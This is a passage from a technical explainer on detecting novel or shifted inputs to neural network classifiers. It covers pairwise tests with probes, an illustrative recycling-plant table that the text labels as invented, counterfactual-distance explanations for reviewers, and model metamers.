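Ponde and colleagues also tested changes within a concept. Photographs of Turkish roads departed clearly from the typical pattern for Indian roads, but the two sets came from different collections, so cameras and framing could explain some of the difference. Photographs of standing cats matched the pattern for sleeping cats about as well as other photographs of sleeping cats did. Missing this difference is harmless if a classifier only has to identify cats, but it would matter to an animal shelter that wants to know when a cat has stopped getting up.

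Ponde and colleagues found a similar lack of separation in text. They took 100 tweets that people had labelled as hateful and 100 that people had not, all about the 2020 US election, and compared their representations in two language models. Distances between the two groups were only 1.01 times the distances within them, where 1 means no separation. The ratios for sentences from Shakespeare and computer science were 1.41 and 1.49. An average over a thousand or more dimensions can hide a difference confined to a few, so the result does not show that the information is missing. The researchers call their findings indicative, given the small samples.

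### A test for disagreement

An overseer can look for harmful disagreements before deployment, in five steps:

1. List the properties that matter, and note for each whether the correct answer changes with it.
2. Build pairs of inputs that differ in one property only. Two photographs of the same object are ideal. Editing also works, as when Anthony and colleagues recoloured charts in skin photographs, but a detector may react to traces of the editing, so some pairs should contain an edit that ought not to matter.
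3. Measure how much the novelty score changes within each pair, and how many inputs cross the threshold.
4. Measure accuracy before and after the change, using the correct answer for the changed input.
5. Train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell changed from unchanged inputs using only their features. Both members of a pair must go into the same half of the data, either for training the probe or for testing it.

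As with Li and colleagues' oracle, a probe that succeeds where the score fails points to poor weighting, not missing information.

Someone should also look through the test inputs. *In or Out?*, the paper that introduced the NINCO dataset, found that more than half the images in some popular sets of "novel" images contained objects from familiar classes.

As an example, imagine a recycling plant where a network sorts photographed bottles into clear glass, green glass and plastic. The staff photograph 400 ordinary bottles, then photograph each again after every change. All the numbers in this table are invented:

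| Change | Flagged as new | Accuracy | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 96% | |
| Water drops on the outside | 62% | 95% | 0.99 |
| Label turned to the back | 5% | 96% | 0.88 |
| Plastic sleeve around the glass | 9% | 58% | 0.97 |
| Liquid left inside | 6% | 0% | 0.53 |

Wet bottles cause unnecessary alarms, so the plant could treat these bottles as familiar when fitting the detector. The turned label goes unnoticed but does no harm.

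The sleeve is dangerous because accuracy drops sharply while the detector rarely flags it. The probe detects the sleeve easily, so the detector might catch it with a different score or an earlier layer.

A bottle with liquid inside should go to a worker, but the network cannot give that answer, so its accuracy on these bottles is zero. Here the probe is close to chance. The staff should train the same probe on features from a broader model such as DINOv2 before concluding that the network's features lack the information. If that probe also fails, the photographs may not show the liquid, or 400 bottles may be too few to learn from. If it reaches about 0.95, the sorting network's features do not preserve the difference, and a new score computed from them is unlikely to help. The plant could then use the broader model's features for detection, or weigh the bottles.

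### Showing a reviewer the nearest training images

Once a detector has flagged an input, a reviewer has to decide what is unusual about it, and a bare score gives no help. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, combine the score with an explanation. For each class $c$ other than the predicted one, they find a counterfactual, which in the simplest version is the training image nearest to the input among those the network assigns to $c$. If $n_c$ is its feature vector, $\mu$ the mean of all training features and $C$ the number of classes, the score is

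$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \ne f(x)} \frac{\lVert n_c - h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x) - \mu\rVert}$$

Low values indicate novelty, assuming that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes. The reviewer sees the nearest training images from the predicted class and from the other classes.

In an example from Stoica and colleagues, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The nearest 3s did not look much like the 8, and some 2s were closer to it in feature space. A reviewer could see at once that the input was neither a 2 nor a 3. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the display with users.

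A reviewer who saw a dog displayed beside its nearest neighbours, all of them cats, would easily spot the difference by eye, even if the network's features had lost it. But the novelty score still depends only on those features, so a dog whose features resemble a cat's is not flagged, and the reviewer never sees the display. On ImageNet-200, the method accepted as familiar 74% of the novel images in SSB-hard, a set that closely resembles the familiar classes.

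Reviewers would therefore need to check some accepted inputs too. If one accepted input in 1,000 is of a new kind, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Checking that many is a lot of work, though displaying each input's neighbours might make each check quicker.

### Differences that people cannot name or cannot see

The five-step test covers only properties that someone thought to list. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds blind spots without a list. The researchers recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations. Everything the network computes after that layer, including its answer, then matches too.

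People sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. When the images were matched at a late layer, people nearly always chose the wrong category, and many of the images were completely unrecognisable. The same happened with spoken words, and with networks trained without labels. Changes to training or architecture reduced the difference between the networks' judgements and people's, but did not eliminate it in any network tested.

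These images, like those that Smith and colleagues found by searching, are unlikely to come from a camera. They show that a network can treat two things as equivalent even when they look nothing alike to a person, but they don't show which blind spots will matter in use.

Many blind spots seem to be specific to individual networks. Feather and colleagues found that most of the images people could not recognise were also unrecognisable to other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched several networks at once and obtained natural-looking, recognisable images even from late layers. A second, differently trained network may therefore detect some differences that the first misses.

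Conversely, networks respond to differences people cannot see. Adversarial examples are the extreme case, where an alteration too small to notice changes the network's answer. A detector that flagged one would be correct even though the input looked familiar to the overseer, so an alarm about a familiar-looking input is not always false. One can test such alarms by measuring the network's accuracy on the inputs that the detector flags but the overseer does not. If accuracy is clearly lower on these than on the inputs the detector accepts, the alarms are worth having even though nobody can see what caused them.
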